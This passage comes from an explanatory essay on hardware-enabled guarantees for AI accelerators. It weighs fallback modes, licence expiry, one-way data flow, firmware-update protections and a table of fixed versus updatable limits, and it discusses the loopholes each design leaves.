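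A fallback would also make disputes between states less dangerous. If the approvers could not agree on new firmware, chips would lose some uses rather than stop working, and a state without a veto would have less to fear from the others. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier development indefinitely.

Petrie and Aarne raise the main objection themselves, which is that nobody can patch a vulnerability found in the fallback without the users' cooperation. Suppose the fallback allows clusters of up to 16 accelerators, and a bug lets 1,000 such clusters exchange data unnoticed. An owner could let the licence expire on purpose and train on 16,000 accelerators. The verifier would have no further licence to withhold, and the owner would have no reason to install a patch.

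The fallback could become too permissive even without a bug. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A connection too slow for clusters to train a model together when the chip is sold may be fast enough five years later. Signed workloads have a similar problem, since people may discover a model's dangers long after the authorities have irrevocably approved it.

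The baseline's level is also hard to choose, because the agreement controls very little if the level is too high, and a very low one makes the guarantee almost worthless. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early devices, though designers might add one later.

A commitment can also be binding without lasting for the chip's whole life. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that owners could commit their devices to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expired, so a missed renewal would be a warning. A mistake in such a rule would last only until the period ended, so fixed terms are a safer way to use irrevocable rules while the technology is new.

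### Protecting owners from later firmware

David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who developed the original flexHEG concept, sets a stricter requirement in his talk *flexHEG* (2025). He wants owners to be sure that the device will never help an authority spy on them or tamper with their data, whatever firmware it receives later. The authority should control only whether a computation may run, and only through policies it has disclosed.

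Dalrymple wants the governance functions to work when data can flow into the device but not out. Even location checks could work this way, if satellites broadcast signed signals and the device calculated its own position. The hardware would have to block outgoing data, because that restriction could not depend on future firmware behaving correctly.

The main version of Petrie's off-switch does not meet this requirement, because the chip has to send out random numbers, about 10 kilobytes per renewal. With daily renewals, 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte a day. A hidden channel of that size would take about 1,000 days to leak a one-terabyte model, but it could leak a 32-byte encryption key at once. Blocks that count licences would probably avoid the problem, since the authoriser can predict the next number without receiving anything from the chip.

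Google has sold phones with a related limit since 2017. Willden (2018) explains in *Insider attack resistance* that the Pixel 2's security module will not accept new password-checking firmware without the user's password, even if Google's signature is genuine. Forcing the update erases the secrets needed to decrypt the user's data. This protects users and also Google's staff, whom a criminal might otherwise coerce into signing malicious firmware.

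An accelerator could do the same. If a regulator forced a repair that the owner distrusted, the chip would erase its stored keys before the new firmware started. Owners who kept backups elsewhere would lose some working time but not their models. But any data they loaded afterwards would be unprotected, so the chip would also need Dalrymple's one-way connection.

### Fixed limits with changeable checks

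A mixed design can make the limits on updates permanent while allowing everything within those limits to be repaired. In the version below, a guarantee module can read the accelerator's memory but has no circuit for writing to it, and controls the accelerator only by slowing it down.

| Subject | Fixed in hardware | Changeable by update |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's data | The module cannot alter data or send any out | Which computations the module examines |
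| Training limit | It must be between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The exact limit and the method of counting |
| Minimum permission | The chip always runs at 1% of full speed or more | The conditions for running faster |
| Approval | Changing the signers needs the highest threshold | Who the signers are |

The fallback is a speed limit because a circuit can enforce one without determining what the chip is doing or how many other chips it is connected to. Engineers could still correct a counting rule that left out 8-bit arithmetic, as in the earlier example. Inspectors would check the fixed circuits once and could review later firmware with less fear of espionage.

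The fixed limits rule out some useful functions. A module that cannot alter data cannot keep a model encrypted until the model passes a safety test, which is one of the uses Dalrymple proposes. A module that sends nothing out cannot produce attestations. An agreement that required attestations would have to let the module send short messages of a fixed length, which would be long enough to contain an encryption key.

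Enough signers acting together could still approve firmware that failed to detect one state's training runs or limited a rival's chips to 1% of their normal speed. A malicious update might also leak data by slowing the chip in a pattern that someone could read from the building's power use. Dalrymple suggests surrounding the hardware with sources of electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise, but a power cable would need its own protection.

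The permanent range could also become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations five years from now would achieve as much as a run of 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> does today. That is more than three times the highest limit the parties had been willing to set, and they could not use an update to forbid the smaller run.

A flaw in the fixed circuits would last as long as the chip. An owner who found a way around the speed limit could get an unrestricted accelerator by letting the licence expire.
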